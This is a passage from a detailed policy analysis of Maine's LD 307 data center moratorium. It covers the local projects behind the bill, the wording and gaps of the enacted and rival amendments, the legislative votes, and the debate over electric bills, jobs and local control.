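City administrator Bryan Kaenrath had signed a letter of intent in June 2025. Councilors saw the details in November, and the public saw them less than a week before the vote on December 16. Councilor Scott Harriman received more than 100 emails and calls, only one of which supported the project, according to The Maine Monitor's *The secretive plan for a Maine data center collapsed in 6 days*. At the meeting, residents objected to the tax deal, the downtown location and the possible effects on utilities and the environment. One opponent, who worked in AI and said he believed in it, compared the company's plan to a GoFundMe appeal, the Sun Journal reported. The council president thought some of the residents' fears were unfounded but saw too many other problems, and all seven councilors voted no.

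After the rejection, lenders took ownership of the mill, and Lewiston officials say other data center developers lost interest once they heard about the city's longer review process and the bill in Augusta.

### Loring

LiquidCool Solutions, a Minnesota company, leased a 115,000-square-foot warehouse at the former Loring Air Force Base in October 2025. It planned to cool its servers without water by submerging them in an oil-based fluid. The building already had 2 megawatts of power, and Versant Power had agreed to supply 24 more. The company talked of eventually reaching 50 megawatts.

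Northern Maine's separate grid has a peak load of about 150 megawatts. In Inside Climate News' *Maine’s First Major Data Center Project Touts Green Innovation*, Hepeng Li, an engineer at the University of Maine, called 50 megawatts "huge" for a grid of that size. Even the 26 megawatts already arranged would be 17 percent of the peak. The developers said the data center would run on renewable power, mainly Canadian hydropower, but New Brunswick Power said it had no supply agreement with them. Versant expected the project to need grid upgrades, which the developers would pay for.

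LiquidCool first hoped for a waiver from LD 307. In March 2026 its vice chair, Herb Zien, said of the 20-megawatt limit, "We can live with that, I think," according to The County's *Maine’s proposed data center ban could restrict facility planned at Loring*. Zien had expected to open about six months after the October announcement, but the company still had not completed its financing, which was a more immediate problem than the bill.

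### Sanford and Houlton

The Sanford project became public because of the proposed moratorium, so the project cannot have been one of the original reasons for the proposal. At first, LD 307 would only have created a study council. On February 12, 2026, its sponsor, Democratic Representative Melanie Sachs, proposed adding a moratorium. Republican Senator Matt Harrington objected that this would harm a data center in his district that was well along in planning. The Sun Journal reported that he had agreed not to discuss the project until its developers were ready.

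A week later the developers described a much less advanced plan for an industrial campus, with no data center company signed yet. The campus would be powered by 300 megawatts of fuel cells, which would run on natural gas for at least the first few years. The developers said it could be completely disconnected from the grid and so would not affect anyone's electric bill. Representative Christopher Kessler replied that a gas buyer of that size could still raise everyone's costs by pushing up gas prices. Sanford's planning director said he knew only what he had read in the news, according to the Sun Journal. In May, after the veto, the city council paused data center development for 91 days, as Maine Morning Star's *Local Maine officials look to pause data center development* (2026) reported.

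The Houlton project stayed secret until its developer had abandoned it. The region's development agency said local energy infrastructure could not support the project's load in time, and The County's *Developer scraps idea for southern Aroostook data center* also listed the pending moratorium as a reason.

### What towns stood to gain

Permanent jobs were the weakest part of the developers' case. Bates Mill once housed a call center with more than 1,000 workers, compared with about 30 for the data center. Loring might employ a dozen people at its full capacity of 50 megawatts, according to The County's *How the technology at Maine’s 1st AI data center will work*. Wiscasset's much larger project promised 100 to 200 permanent jobs, plus roughly 1,700 to 2,300 during construction.

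Tax revenue was a better argument for the campus. Sanford's city manager, Steven Buck, said the project could increase the city's taxable property by 80 percent and cut the tax burden on existing owners by 60 percent, or $3,000 a year on a $400,000 home. If city spending stayed the same, though, an 80 percent larger tax base would cut the tax rate by 44 percent, not 60, and save that homeowner about $2,200. That is still a large saving, but it assumes that Sanford would keep the new tax revenue rather than return most of it to the developer, as Lewiston had planned to do.

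Reusing old industrial sites was a benefit at Lewiston and Loring, where the buildings already stood. The argument for reuse was weaker in Wiscasset, where the old plant had left power lines but the data center would have been built on undeveloped, mostly wooded land.

### Which objections fit the Maine projects

The complaint about secrecy came from experience in Maine, where officials or legislators had kept quiet about projects in Wiscasset, Lewiston and Sanford at developers' request. Kaenrath called Lewiston's process typical of development projects but said the developer should have held public meetings early on. Chrostowsky said the NDA gave Wiscasset access to the developer's financial information but now has doubts about signing it. In *Testimony of Representative Melanie Sachs introducing LD 307*, Sachs (2026) wanted the council to consider whether to prohibit NDAs and to help towns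 that lacked the technical staff to judge a proposal.

Objections about land also differed by town. Wiscasset residents wanted to protect woods and land that could be used for housing, while people in Lewiston wanted a busier downtown.

Concern about electric bills came from both projects in Maine and costs in other states. Our Power's *Enact a NO LOOPHOLES Moratorium on Maine Data Centers!*, a petition for the bill, said data centers had cost electricity customers $9.3 billion in one year, but the places it named were all outside New England. Maine had seen no such increase, but its Public Advocate, Heather Sanborn, asked in December 2025 who would pay if even small projects like Lewiston and Loring led to costly grid upgrades or their developers went bankrupt. The concern was most justified in Wiscasset because of the size of that project's load.

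Fears about water were based mostly on problems in other parts of the country. The director of Defend Our Health, a Maine nonprofit, told The Maine Monitor of taps running dry near data centers there. Lewiston's developer planned a closed-loop cooling system to keep water use low, and Loring's design used no cooling water. Sanford's water district had more than twice the capacity the whole campus would need, and its superintendent thought such a big customer could lower everyone else's rates. In Wiscasset, the NDA kept residents from learning how much water the project would use.

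Nobody in Maine had lived beside a large data center, so complaints about noise also relied on other states' experience. But the local plans included equipment that might cause noise and air pollution, with gas turbines in downtown Lewiston and diesel backup generators at Loring, next to the Mi'kmaq Nation and a national wildlife refuge. A California researcher told Inside Climate News that generators running 20 to 40 hours a year should do little harm.

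Some of the opposition came from distrust of AI, which had little to do with any particular site. Our Power warned in its petition that data centers would speed up job losses from AI. Three Maine health and environmental groups signed a December 2025 letter with the same warning, which called for a nationwide halt to new data centers. Food & Water Watch, a national environmental group, organized the letter.

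### The campaign for a pause

Residents started the local campaigns. In Wiscasset, Richard Davis, a retired professor who lived near the site, helped found Protect Wiscasset. Sarah Demarest, an independent project manager, rallied opponents in Lewiston. The Daily Yonder's *As data centers look to rural New England, Maine considers a moratorium* (2026) reports that Slingshot, a New England environmental health group, helped both campaigns.

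According to Foley Hoag, Maine's Artificial Intelligence Task Force recommended a playbook for responding to data center proposals in October 2025. At the February 5 hearing on LD 307, the Natural Resources Council of Maine, a conservation group with nearly 20,000 members and supporters, suggested that legislators consider a moratorium until rules were in place. But its representative, Shapiro, thought that under strict conditions data centers could help pay for clean energy and keep rates affordable (*Testimony in Support of LD 307*, 2026). Sachs proposed the moratorium a week after the hearing.

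Our Power then led the public campaign. Its director, Seth Berry, had once chaired the legislative committee handling the bill. The group counted 4,900 letters to legislators and the governor by April 14 and nearly 6,880 by the veto, according to Maine Morning Star's *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban*. Maine Conservation Voters also backed the pause.

A lawyer at Preti Flaherty had warned Wiscasset about its project, but the firm now represented the developers in Sanford and Jay. Under the name "Next Century Maine," it ran social media ads in 28 House districts asking residents to support exemptions for projects already underway, O'Connor reported in *Maine lawmakers targeted by social media campaign opposing data center ban*. Amy Roeder, a Bangor Democrat in one of those districts, said no constituent had asked her to prioritize data centers.

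### What Mainers thought

Letters from a petition drive can't establish Berry's claim that Maine people "overwhelmingly" supported the bill. A University of New Hampshire poll in November 2025 asked Mainers about AI in general. *How Do Mainers Really Feel About AI?* (Palanza, 2025) reports that 70 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade. Among younger people, 85 percent expected AI to have a negative effect, compared with 52 percent of those over 65.

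Two polls published in June 2026, after the veto, found majority opposition to local data centers. UMass Lowell (2026) found that 72 percent of likely voters opposed an AI data center in their own community and 28 percent supported one. The UNH Survey Center (2026) found that nearly two-thirds opposed a data center in their own town or city, but only a plurality favored halting new ones statewide. Some Mainers therefore opposed a data center nearby without favoring a statewide halt.

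## What LD 307 would have done, clause by clause

LD 307 reached the legislature in January 2025 as a concept draft, a placeholder for legislators to fill in later. In March 2026 the Energy, Utilities and Technology Committee split over what to put in it. Some members backed Committee Amendment A, which paused approvals of all large data centers and set up a study council. Others backed Committee Amendment B, which had the same pause and much the same council but let developers ask the PUC for an exemption. A third group opposed the bill. According to LegiScan's *ME LD307* (2026), both chambers enacted Amendment A with one change from the House floor, which concerned only the council's funding.

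### The freeze on approvals

The moratorium is in Section 1 of the Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*. Until November 1, 2027, it would have barred any municipality, state agency or "quasi-independent state entity" from accepting an application for a data center "with a load of 20 megawatts or more," or issuing a "permit, certificate or other approval" for its development, construction or operation.

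These words applied to governments, not builders, so a developer who already held every approval could have kept building. Section 1 contained no penalty for anyone who did. Maine House Democrats nonetheless described the bill as a pause on construction when they announced its final passage.

A bar on issuing approvals alone would have stopped new projects during the freeze. The bar on accepting applications would have delayed them further, because developers could not have filed early and had decisions ready when the freeze ended. The DEP takes seven to nine months to review a wastewater license, so a developer who had not applied for one before the freeze would have waited until mid-2028 to get it. Section 1 did not forbid staff from reviewing applications already accepted, but they could not have issued approvals during the freeze.

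Maine law defines a quasi-independent state entity as an independent board, commission or agency that the legislature created for a governmental purpose and that gets some of its money from taxes or fees. The Maine Office of Policy and Legal Analysis' *Review of Quasi Independent State Entities* (2022) lists the Finance Authority of Maine, the Maine Turnpike Authority and the University of Maine System as examples. LD 307 did not refer to this definition, but a court would probably have used it. The Finance Authority lends money to businesses, so a developer might have asked whether a loan counted as an "other approval" for a data center's development. The preceding words, "permit" and "certificate," suggest that the phrase meant permission and not financing, but the text was ambiguous.

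The list left out quasi-municipal entities, Maine's usual term for local bodies, such as water and sewer districts, that are legally separate from the town. Under Amendment A, such a water district could probably have agreed to serve a large data center during the freeze. Central Maine Power and Versant Power are investor-owned, so they too could have kept studying grid connections and signing agreements. A developer could therefore have spent the freeze preparing everything that did not need government approval.

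Section 1 opened with "Notwithstanding any provision of law to the contrary," so the freeze would have overridden conflicting state laws, including any deadline for a town or agency to decide on an application.

#### What counted as a data center

The definition covered any facility that primarily held computing equipment, whatever its purpose, so the freeze would have applied to a large enough cryptocurrency mine or university supercomputer. A factory with a big server room is a harder case, since the factory as a whole does not primarily hold computers. But the definition included "a facility within a larger structure," so officials would probably have checked whether the server room alone drew 20 megawatts.

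Legislators had used a similar definition a year earlier in LD 912, the law on data centers at industrial sites that generate their own power, as PolicyRisk's *ME LD912 132* shows.

#### The automatic end date

Section 1 would have been repealed automatically on November 1, 2027, so developers would have known exactly when they could apply. In early March, the committee had instead tied the end of the freeze to the adjournment of a session of the next legislature. The Sun Journal reported that Sachs, the bill's sponsor, expected that adjournment around October 2027.

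The November date also left time to put permanent rules in place. The Maine Legislature lists June 16, 2027, as the statutory adjournment date for the first session of the 133rd Legislature, which was to convene in December 2026. Ordinary Maine laws take effect 90 days after adjournment, so if legislators finished on time, new rules could have taken effect in mid-September, more than six weeks before the freeze ended.

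### The Coordination Council

Section 2 would have created the Maine Data Center Coordination Council, an advisory body within the state energy department. The energy commissioner or a designee would have chaired the council, which would have had 13 other members. The Office of the Governor of Maine (2026) called it a 13-member council, not counting the chair.

Six of the 13 members would have been the heads of public bodies, or people they chose to represent them. The bodies were the PUC, the DEP, the Office of the Public Advocate, the Office of Community Affairs, the Department of Economic and Community Development, and the Maine Connectivity Authority, which works on broadband. Three would have represented electric utilities: one for Central Maine Power, one for Versant Power, and one for the state's cooperative and municipally owned utilities. The other four seats were for the Maine Municipal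 Association, the Wabanaki Alliance, an environmental group and a labor organization.

The data center industry had no seat, and neither did large business customers or people living near a proposed site. Amendment B would have added one member with technical expertise in data center design and operation. Amendment A would have let the chair invite such experts to help, but not as members.

The council had eight tasks:

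1. Review data center laws that other states had considered or passed.
2. Evaluate forecasts of data center load in Maine and New England, and what that load would mean for grid equipment and reliability.
3. Find ways to protect ratepayers, such as cost allocation, impact fees, efficiency standards, obligations to supply energy, and cutting use when power is short.
4. Review how existing state programs and financial tools apply to data centers.
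5. Assess effects on water, emissions, land and host communities, and find ways to limit them.
6. Consider what information developers should have to share, including how they use nondisclosure agreements.
7. Offer towns guidance on judging a project's effects and benefits, including the use of community benefit agreements.
8. Recommend clearer roles and timelines for agencies, utilities and towns when a developer makes an inquiry.

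The sixth and seventh tasks matched problems in Wiscasset and Lewiston, where residents learned of projects late and officials had to judge technical proposals with little help. The third task's obligations to supply energy could have addressed the regional price of power, which rates and contracts for power lines mostly cannot. But the council could only make recommendations, and could not set rates, approve a project or end the freeze early.

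The council would have had to hold at least five meetings, take public comment on its draft findings, and submit a final report to the governor and the legislature's energy committee by February 1, 2027. The committee could then have introduced a bill based on the report. Since the law would not have taken effect until late July 2026, the council would have had about six months for all eight tasks.

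Amendment A gave the energy department $95,000 from the state's General Fund to hire technical and facilitation help. The House changed this on April 13. An amendment from Representative Gattine of Westbrook removed the appropriation and let the department ask the PUC for reimbursement, according to the Maine Legislature's *Fiscal Note for House Amendment to Committee Amendment "A"*. The PUC is funded by assessments on the utilities it regulates, so the change probably moved the cost from taxpayers to ratepayers. If Maine's homes had paid all of it, each would have owed a one-time charge of 13 cents.

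### The rival version, Committee Amendment B

The version of the bill that the legislature did not enact was longer and more detailed. The text of Amendment B, as the Maine Legislature published it, differed from Amendment A in these ways:

| | Amendment A (enacted) | Amendment B (not enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies that could not approve projects | Municipalities, state agencies, quasi-independent state entities | Municipalities, state agencies, quasi-municipal entities |
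| Measure of size | "Load," with no definition | Projected or current electricity use, added up across one site |
| Exemptions | None | By order of the PUC |
| State incentives | No halt | Halt for data centers of 20 MW or more |
| Council | Chair and 13 members | Chair and 14 members |
| One-time cost | $95,000 | $296,608 |

#### Exemption orders

Under Amendment B, a developer could have petitioned the PUC for an exemption order, which would have let towns and agencies process the developer's applications as usual. The PUC would have ruled on the petition after an adjudicatory proceeding, a formal case in which the parties present evidence.

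To qualify for the exemption, a developer would have needed control of the site before the law took effect, through ownership, a purchase agreement, a long-term lease or an option. By the same date, the developer would also have needed either a binding agreement to connect to the grid or written confirmation from the utility that the site had enough capacity without upgrades paid for through other customers' rates. This deadline would have limited the exemption to projects already underway.

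The developer also had to show that it could promptly sign a construction contract and commit substantial money to the project, though it did not need to have done so already. LiquidCool had a lease and a promise of power at Loring but had not completed its financing, so it might have struggled to persuade the PUC of this.

Under the remaining tests, the developer needed an arrangement with the utility that made the project pay the full cost of any upgrades it required. The PUC also had to find that the data center would not materially raise T&D costs for ratepayers, harm local water or wastewater systems, or raise costs for other gas customers. Amendment B did not define "materially," so the PUC would have had to decide how large an increase was acceptable. The PUC could deny an exemption even to a project that met every test, and it could attach conditions to any exemption it granted.

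None of these tests covered the regional price of electricity. A data center could have paid for every line and substation it needed and still raised other customers' supply rates. The PUC might have used its general discretion to refuse an exemption for that reason, but Amendment B did not require it to consider the effect on supply rates.

If an exempted data center lowered T&D rates by helping to pay for the existing grid, Amendment B would have required the PUC to pass the reduction on to ratepayers no later than the next general rate case or stranded-cost case.

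#### The 100-megawatt limit and the halt to incentives

Before November 2027, an exempted data center would have needed PUC approval to raise its demand above the level in its petition. The PUC could have approved an increase only if the project still met all the tests and the utility would deliver no more than 100 megawatts to it. That limit applied only to increases, so a developer who asked for 150 megawatts at the start would have faced no numerical cap. Power generated on site would not have counted toward the 100 megawatts.

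Amendment B would also have stopped state agencies from giving grants, loans, certain tax credits and other discretionary benefits to data centers of 20 megawatts or more, unless the incentives were already legally binding. The ban had no exception for projects with exemption orders, so a data center could have received permission to build but not new incentives.

This restriction would have left much of a deal like Lewiston's untouched. The city had planned to return its own property tax revenue to the developer, but Amendment B named only state bodies and state-funded incentives. An automatic tax exemption for business equipment would probably have remained available too, because it is not a discretionary award.

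The exemption process accounted for the whole difference in cost. The PUC expected to need $201,608 for consultants, more than twice the council's budget.

Sachs later offered a floor amendment that would have added exemptions to Amendment A. The PUC would have applied extra review criteria and could have charged filing fees to cover its costs, according to the Maine Legislature's fiscal note. The House rejected the amendment on April 6 by 115 votes to 29 (Maine House of Representatives, *Roll Call No. 735*, 2026). The enacted bill therefore had no exemption for any project of 20 megawatts or more.

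### How the enacted text applied to difficult cases

Most of the doubtful cases come from the word "load," which Amendment A did not define.

A 19-megawatt data center would have been free to apply for permits, even though it could use as much electricity as about 25,000 Maine homes. But the developer would have had to count all the power the facility draws, including cooling, because that is what load ordinarily means. The freeze would have applied to a plan for 19 megawatts of servers and 3 megawatts of cooling, since its total load would have been 22 megawatts.

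Two 15-megawatt buildings on one site might have escaped the moratorium. Amendment A defined a data center as a "facility," which could be "a freestanding structure," so a developer could have argued that each building was a separate 15-megawatt data center. A town could have answered that two buildings with the same owner and substation were one facility. Amendment B would have prevented this dispute by adding up the load across the whole site. The developer could have pointed out that legislators had the option of this rule and enacted a bill without it. That is only modest evidence of their intent, because they were choosing between two whole amendments and may have rejected Amendment B because of its exemptions.

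A related problem arises when a project is built in phases, such as when a developer applies for 15 megawatts now and plans to add another 15 later. Maine Conservation Voters' *Governor Mills Vetoes Bill to Pause Large Scale AI Data Center Development* (2026) described the threshold as "projected" demand, which would count the later phase from the start. The enacted text did not include that word. Officials would have had to project some demand anyway, because an unbuilt data center has no load, but they would have had to decide whether to count only the phase in the application or the developer's whole plan.

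If officials counted only the first phase, they could have approved it. An application for the second phase would then have been for a 30-megawatt data center, which the freeze would have blocked. A developer might have avoided that block by getting a permit for a large building at the start and filling it with servers gradually. Amendment A restricted approvals, not electricity use, so it gave officials no way to stop the added servers if they needed no new approval.

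On-site generation probably would not have exempted a project, because the more natural reading of a data center's "load" is the power it uses, wherever that power comes from. Amendment B supports this reading, since its 100-megawatt limit specified power delivered through a utility's facilities but its 20-megawatt threshold did not. Sanford's developers, who said their campus could run off the grid, could have argued that "load" means demand on a utility's system and that theirs would be zero. An off-grid project might also have found it hard to get an exemption under Amendment B, which required an agreement with a utility or written confirmation of its capacity.

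A project with some of its permits would have kept them but could not have obtained the rest. A developer with a town's approval but no DEP permit, for example, would have had to wait until November 2027. The freeze also covered approvals for "operation," so a finished building could have sat idle if it still needed an air license for its generators. Sachs had said she did not mean to impede projects already well underway, such as Loring, but nothing in the enacted text protected them.

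Developers with applications already under review might have relied on a general Maine rule that new laws do not affect pending permit applications. An application counts as pending only after the reviewing authority has checked it at least once against the legal requirements, according to FindLaw's *Construction and effect of repealing and amending Acts* (2025). Even a developer who met that test would probably have lost, because LD 307 applied notwithstanding any law to the contrary, including this rule. A developer with a lot of money at stake could still have sued. In a 2026 case against a town council, the Maine Supreme Judicial Court decided the meaning of "pending" without deferring to the council.

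Amendment A also left a gap around conditional approvals. For example, a town might have approved a project before the freeze on the condition that the developer later submit a final drainage plan. Amendment B would have barred officials from making such an approval "finally effective." Amendment A had no equivalent, so the outcome would have depended on whether the town's final sign-off counted as a new approval or as part of carrying out the old one.

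### When the freeze would have begun

LD 307 had no emergency preamble, a clause that lets a Maine law take effect immediately if two-thirds of all members elected to each chamber vote for it. Two-thirds is 101 votes in the House and 24 in the Senate, more than the bill received in any roll call. Without the clause, Maine's constitution delays a new law until 90 days after the legislature adjourns.

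Legislators finished most of their work on April 14, 2026, but did not formally adjourn that night because they planned to return on April 29 to consider vetoes (Preti Flaherty, 2026). The 90 days therefore ran from April 29. The Maine Legislature's *Legislative Digest of Bills and Summaries of Enacted Laws* (2026) gives July 29, 2026, as the effective date for the session's ordinary laws.

If LD 307 had become law, the freeze would have lasted about 15 months, from July 29, 2026, through October 31, 2027. Beveridge & Diamond called it an 18-month pause, which is roughly the time from the bill's passage to the end date.

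During the three months before July 29, towns and agencies could have kept accepting applications and issuing permits, and LD 307 would not have canceled anything they approved. Developers near the end of a local review would have had a strong reason to finish it by then, but those who still had to apply for a DEP wastewater license would have had almost no chance of getting it in time.

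## How the bill passed, and the arguments for and against a pause

LD 307 was a one-sentence placeholder for its first year. The January 2025 text, which appears in BillTrack50's *An Act to Establish the Maine Data Center Coordination Council*, proposed only to "update certain laws regarding energy, utilities and technology." Legislators carried the bill over twice in 2025 without adding any detail. Its sponsor, Representative Melanie Sachs of Freeport, was House chair of the energy committee that held it.

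### From study council to moratorium

The first real draft went out to interested groups on January 30, 2026, and contained only the study council. When Sachs presented it at the public hearing on February 5, she told the committee that the council was "not about accelerating or discouraging development." She proposed the moratorium a week later. The committee held more work sessions but no second hearing, so the public never had a formal chance to testify on the pause. The governor's office pointed out this sequence in the veto letter.

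The pause's proposed end date changed several times. A business lobbying newsletter, *Weekly Advocacy Update February 23rd, 2026* (2026), described a draft under which the pause would have lasted until July 2028. By the committee's vote on March 5, the end date had moved up to roughly October 2027, and the printed amendment set it at November 1, 2027.

That vote was bitter. The Sun Journal reported that Senator Matt Harrington, the Sanford Republican whose objection had first made his district's project known, accused Sachs of pursuing a "personal vendetta." Representative Valli Geiger, a Rockland Democrat, said she was disappointed by the idea that anyone would bring a bill just to upset a colleague. Representative Christopher Kessler, a South Portland Democrat, had wanted to give the Sanford project "a fair shake" but grew more concerned as he learned about it.

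Records of the result seem to conflict. The Sun Journal reported an 8–5 vote along party lines, while FastDemocracy's *An Act Regarding Energy, Utilities And Technology* lists 11 members in favor and 2 against. The Maine House of Representatives' *The House Calendar* (2026) explains the difference, because the committee sent out three competing reports:

- Report A, the pause without exemptions, had eight supporters, all Democrats.
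- Report B, the pause with exemptions from the PUC, had three: Harrington and Republican Representatives Steven Foster and Nathan Wadsworth.
- Report C, against the bill in any form, had two: Republican Representatives Mathew McIntyre and Reagan Paul.

Eleven of the 13 members therefore endorsed some kind of pause. The Republicans who signed Report B may only have wanted a milder bill in case one passed, since Harrington and Foster both argued against a moratorium.

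### First passage and enactment

A Maine bill needs two rounds of approval in each chamber. The first, called passage to be engrossed, settles the text. The second, enactment, sends the bill to the governor. The docket in LegiScan's *An Act to Establish the Maine Data Center Coordination Council* gives these roll calls:

| Date (2026) | Chamber | Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 | House | Accept Report A | 80 | 62 |
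| April 6 | House | Add exemptions | 29 | 115 |
| April 6 | House | Passage to be engrossed | 82 | 62 |
| April 8 | Senate | Accept Report A | 21 | 14 |
| April 8 | House | Enactment, first vote | 83 | 66 |
| April 14 | House | Enactment, final vote | 79 | 62 |
| April 14 | Senate | Enactment | 21 | 13 |

As of April 9, both chambers had approved the bill's text and the House had voted to enact it, but the Senate had not. That day the Senate put the bill on its special appropriations table, where bills that cost money wait until legislators decide which ones to fund. Some reports nevertheless put final approval at April 8 or 9. Budion (2026), in *Landmark data center moratorium passes Maine Legislature*, wrote on April 9 that lawmakers had given "final approval," although the same article said the bill was waiting for funding.

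The House had to enact the bill a second time because an amendment changed its funding. On April 13, Senator Rotundo of Androscoggin took the bill off the table and tried to reopen its text. Senator Stewart of Aroostook objected, and the Senate sent the bill back toward the House by referring it to the Appropriations Committee. The House adopted the amendment, which moved the council's cost to the PUC, and the Senate agreed the same day. The House enacted the amended bill on April 14, and the Senate followed that evening, one day before the legislature's statutory adjournment date.

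### How bipartisan the support was

In a statement from Maine House Democrats after the final vote, Sachs thanked legislators for "strong, bipartisan support." Maine Conservation Voters later accused Mills of overriding the legislature's "bipartisan will."

Some members crossed party lines in the 82–62 House vote of April 6. At least three Republicans (David Boyer, John Eder and David Woodsome) voted yes, and at least one Democrat, Tiffany Roberts, voted no. The Maine House of Representatives' *Roll Call No. 736* (2026) lists votes by name but not by party, so the party affiliations here come from PolicyRisk, with Roberts's taken from its *Maine LD 2173*.

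Support for the bill was therefore bipartisan only in a narrow sense, and calling it "strong" is an exaggeration. No Republican on the committee signed the report that became the bill, and Sachs was the bill's only sponsor. The Maine Wire (2026) described the votes to accept that report as falling along "nearly partisan lines" in both chambers. From March 26 to April 14, House support stayed at 56 or 57 percent of those voting, so three weeks of debate and advertising changed little. The yes vote in the Senate stayed at 21. The Maine Senate's *Roll Call #955* (2026) shows one fewer no vote on April 14 than on April 8 and lists Jeff Timberlake, an Androscoggin Republican who had spoken against the bill, as excused.

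### The failed attempts to add exemptions

Report B was the first attempt to exempt projects already underway. It never got its own floor vote because the House accepted Report A instead. Sachs herself made the second attempt by proposing the April 6 amendment, which would have let the PUC grant exemptions. The Sun Journal described it as an exemption for the Jay project, which Mills had publicly supported.

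The House defeated the amendment 115–29, and Sachs voted against it. So did the nine other House members of her committee, including Foster and Wadsworth, who had signed a report with exemptions a month earlier. Comparing the roll call with the vote on the bill that followed it shows where the opposition came from:

| | Voted for the bill | Voted against the bill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| For exemptions | 19 | 10 | 29 |
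| Against exemptions | 63 | 52 | 115 |
| Total | 82 | 62 | 144 |

Supporters of the moratorium could not have defeated the amendment alone. If the 52 members who opposed both the exemptions and the bill had voted for the exemptions, the amendment would have passed 81–63. Their motives are uncertain. Some may have disliked letting the PUC choose among projects, and others may have thought Mills was more likely to veto a bill that did nothing for Jay.

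The bill's supporters had their own reason to vote against exemptions. Our Power had petitioned legislators to pass Committee Amendment A with "no loopholes." Three of the ten members who wanted exemptions but opposed the bill represented Livermore Falls, Rumford and Mexico, mill towns in the same river valley as Jay.

Budion wrote that both chambers had rejected an exemption process, but the docket lists a vote on an exemption amendment only in the House. The Senate rejected exemptions indirectly, by accepting Report A. Mills repeated her request at a budget signing in Bangor on April 10, but when legislators reopened the text three days later, they changed only the funding.

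### What the hearing witnesses supported

Many groups that testified for LD 307 in February were supporting a study, so their testimony is weak evidence that they wanted a pause. Central Maine Power, one of these groups, said a council could identify needed grid upgrades and help prevent unexpected costs for existing customers (Kathleen Bowman, 2026, *Testimony in Support of LD 307*). The Office of the Public Advocate preferred broad planning to laws aimed at single projects, such as the 2025 limit on data centers at sites like the Millinocket mill (Most, 2026, *Testimony in Support LD 307*).

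Organized labor had mixed interests. The Maine Labor Climate Council, an alliance of 16 unions, supported the study because it wanted both construction jobs and protection from higher bills. But its policy director asked legislators to remember that building workers "need to build things to work" (Cuddy, *Maine Labor Climate Council testimony in support of LD 307*). Nationally, the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, with about 900,000 members, urged members to lobby Congress against moratoria, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use*. In a separate statement, the union opposed moratorium bills because they "eliminate good-paying union construction jobs," according to E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*.

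### Whether existing permits were enough

Supporters wanted time to write rules before large projects arrived. Sachs told Bloomberg Government's *Maine Lawmakers Pass First-in-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026) that other states had let the industry grow first and were now "trying to claw back" what they had allowed. Senator Nicole Grohoski, a Hancock County Democrat, said she did not want to rule out data centers forever, but she objected that Maine lacked the regulations to ensure that a project would not leave the people it affected worse off.

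Foster replied that data centers already had to meet environmental and local regulations. He called fears of huge facilities "contrary to reality," saying Maine would not get ones as large as those in other states. Harrington called the bill "a solution in search of a problem."

Foster was largely right about land, water and air, but his argument about electricity was weaker, since no state permit depends on how much power a data center draws. His point about size was also doubtful, since the Sanford developers had already announced a 300-megawatt campus.

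A better objection was that Maine could have studied data centers without stopping them. The state energy department had supported the council in February partly because there was little pressure to build. Colan testified that the department expected the council to finish its recommendations "in advance of substantial interest in the Maine market." If that was correct, a pause would have prevented little harm because it would have blocked little construction.

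The Sanford and Jay proposals became public soon afterward, and the department's estimate then seemed to have understated the urgency. Sachs said that several projects had surfaced only after she introduced her proposal. Seth Berry, Our Power's director, later told Common Dreams that the department had been working secretly with developers and had failed to disclose this at the hearing. Whatever the department knew, the news of two large projects within weeks strengthened the case for a pause, because without one a developer could have obtained permits while the council was still meeting.

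### Electric bills and the loss of large customers

Senator Mark Lawrence, a York County Democrat who served on the energy committee, argued that Mainers already faced rising gas, oil and electricity prices. He said the state should not "add an additional risk on energy costs" when it had time to study the matter. Geiger said data centers use tremendous amounts of electricity and employ very few people after construction.

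The opposing argument is that a pause could also keep bills high, by turning away customers who would help pay for the grid. Even Shapiro of the Natural Resources Council of Maine, who supported the bill, saw a possible benefit to ratepayers if developers paid for the grid upgrades they needed and supplied all their power from new renewable sources, and if regulators treated data centers as a separate class of customer, as Minnesota had decided to do. LiquidCool made a related argument for its Loring project, saying it would use power from generation "already in place and underutilized," The Maine Monitor reported.

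The cost of a pause depends on whether developers come back afterward. As an illustration, suppose a 100-megawatt data center on good terms would save a typical home $1.44 a month on delivery charges. If a 15-month freeze only delayed those savings, the home would lose about $22. If the developer gave up on Maine, the home would lose about $260 over 15 years. A data center on bad terms that added $1.55 a month would cost the same home about $280 over those 15 years.

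For ratepayers, a short delay is a low-cost way to guard against a bad deal if the good projects wait, but it is much less attractive if they leave. It would not protect ratepayers from higher supply prices caused by data centers elsewhere in New England.

### State rules and local choice

LD 307 would have barred towns from approving large data centers, though they could still have rejected them. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said this would "deprive local communities of the opportunity to compete for investment and jobs." Timberlake said he would not vote against business growth in "a community that's dying for commerce." The Maine State Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill partly because it thought business had too little representation on the council (*Weekly Legislative Update*, 2026). The chamber's president, Patrick Woodcock, urged Mills in a letter to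 veto the bill, saying a data center could help Jay recover the jobs and tax revenue it lost when its mill closed.

Sachs answered that data centers have a "regional and statewide impact," that few zoning rules apply across Maine, and that local permitting is not always strong. Her argument is strongest for electricity, because a town that approves a data center collects the property tax while customers in hundreds of other towns may share the cost of the power lines. It is weaker for noise or the use of an old mill, where most of the harm and benefit stay in the town.

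Some local officials wanted the state to act. On April 13, the day before final enactment, the Bangor City Council adopted its own six-month moratorium, and one member cited the lack of a state framework to guide local rules. Grohoski thought developers needed statewide rules too. If residents did not trust the state to protect them, she said, they would keep stopping projects one by one, and data centers were "not going to happen anyhow." Residents had already stopped projects in Lewiston and Wiscasset.

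On the day it enacted LD 307, the legislature also sent Mills a tax bill, LD 713, sponsored by Representative Kristen Cloutier, a Lewiston Democrat. It would bar data centers that began operating after July from the state's business equipment tax exemption and from an incentive program called Dirigo. A town could then tax a data center's servers as well as its building, which would bring in more money but make the town less attractive to developers.

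### A short pause and its signal to investors

Sachs called the bill a "thoughtful, pragmatic pause." She said that elsewhere in the country, promised jobs had not appeared and the effects on communities had been larger than developers predicted. Jim Walsh of Food & Water Watch, which backed the moratorium, said most of the jobs would be short-term construction work for people from outside the host towns.

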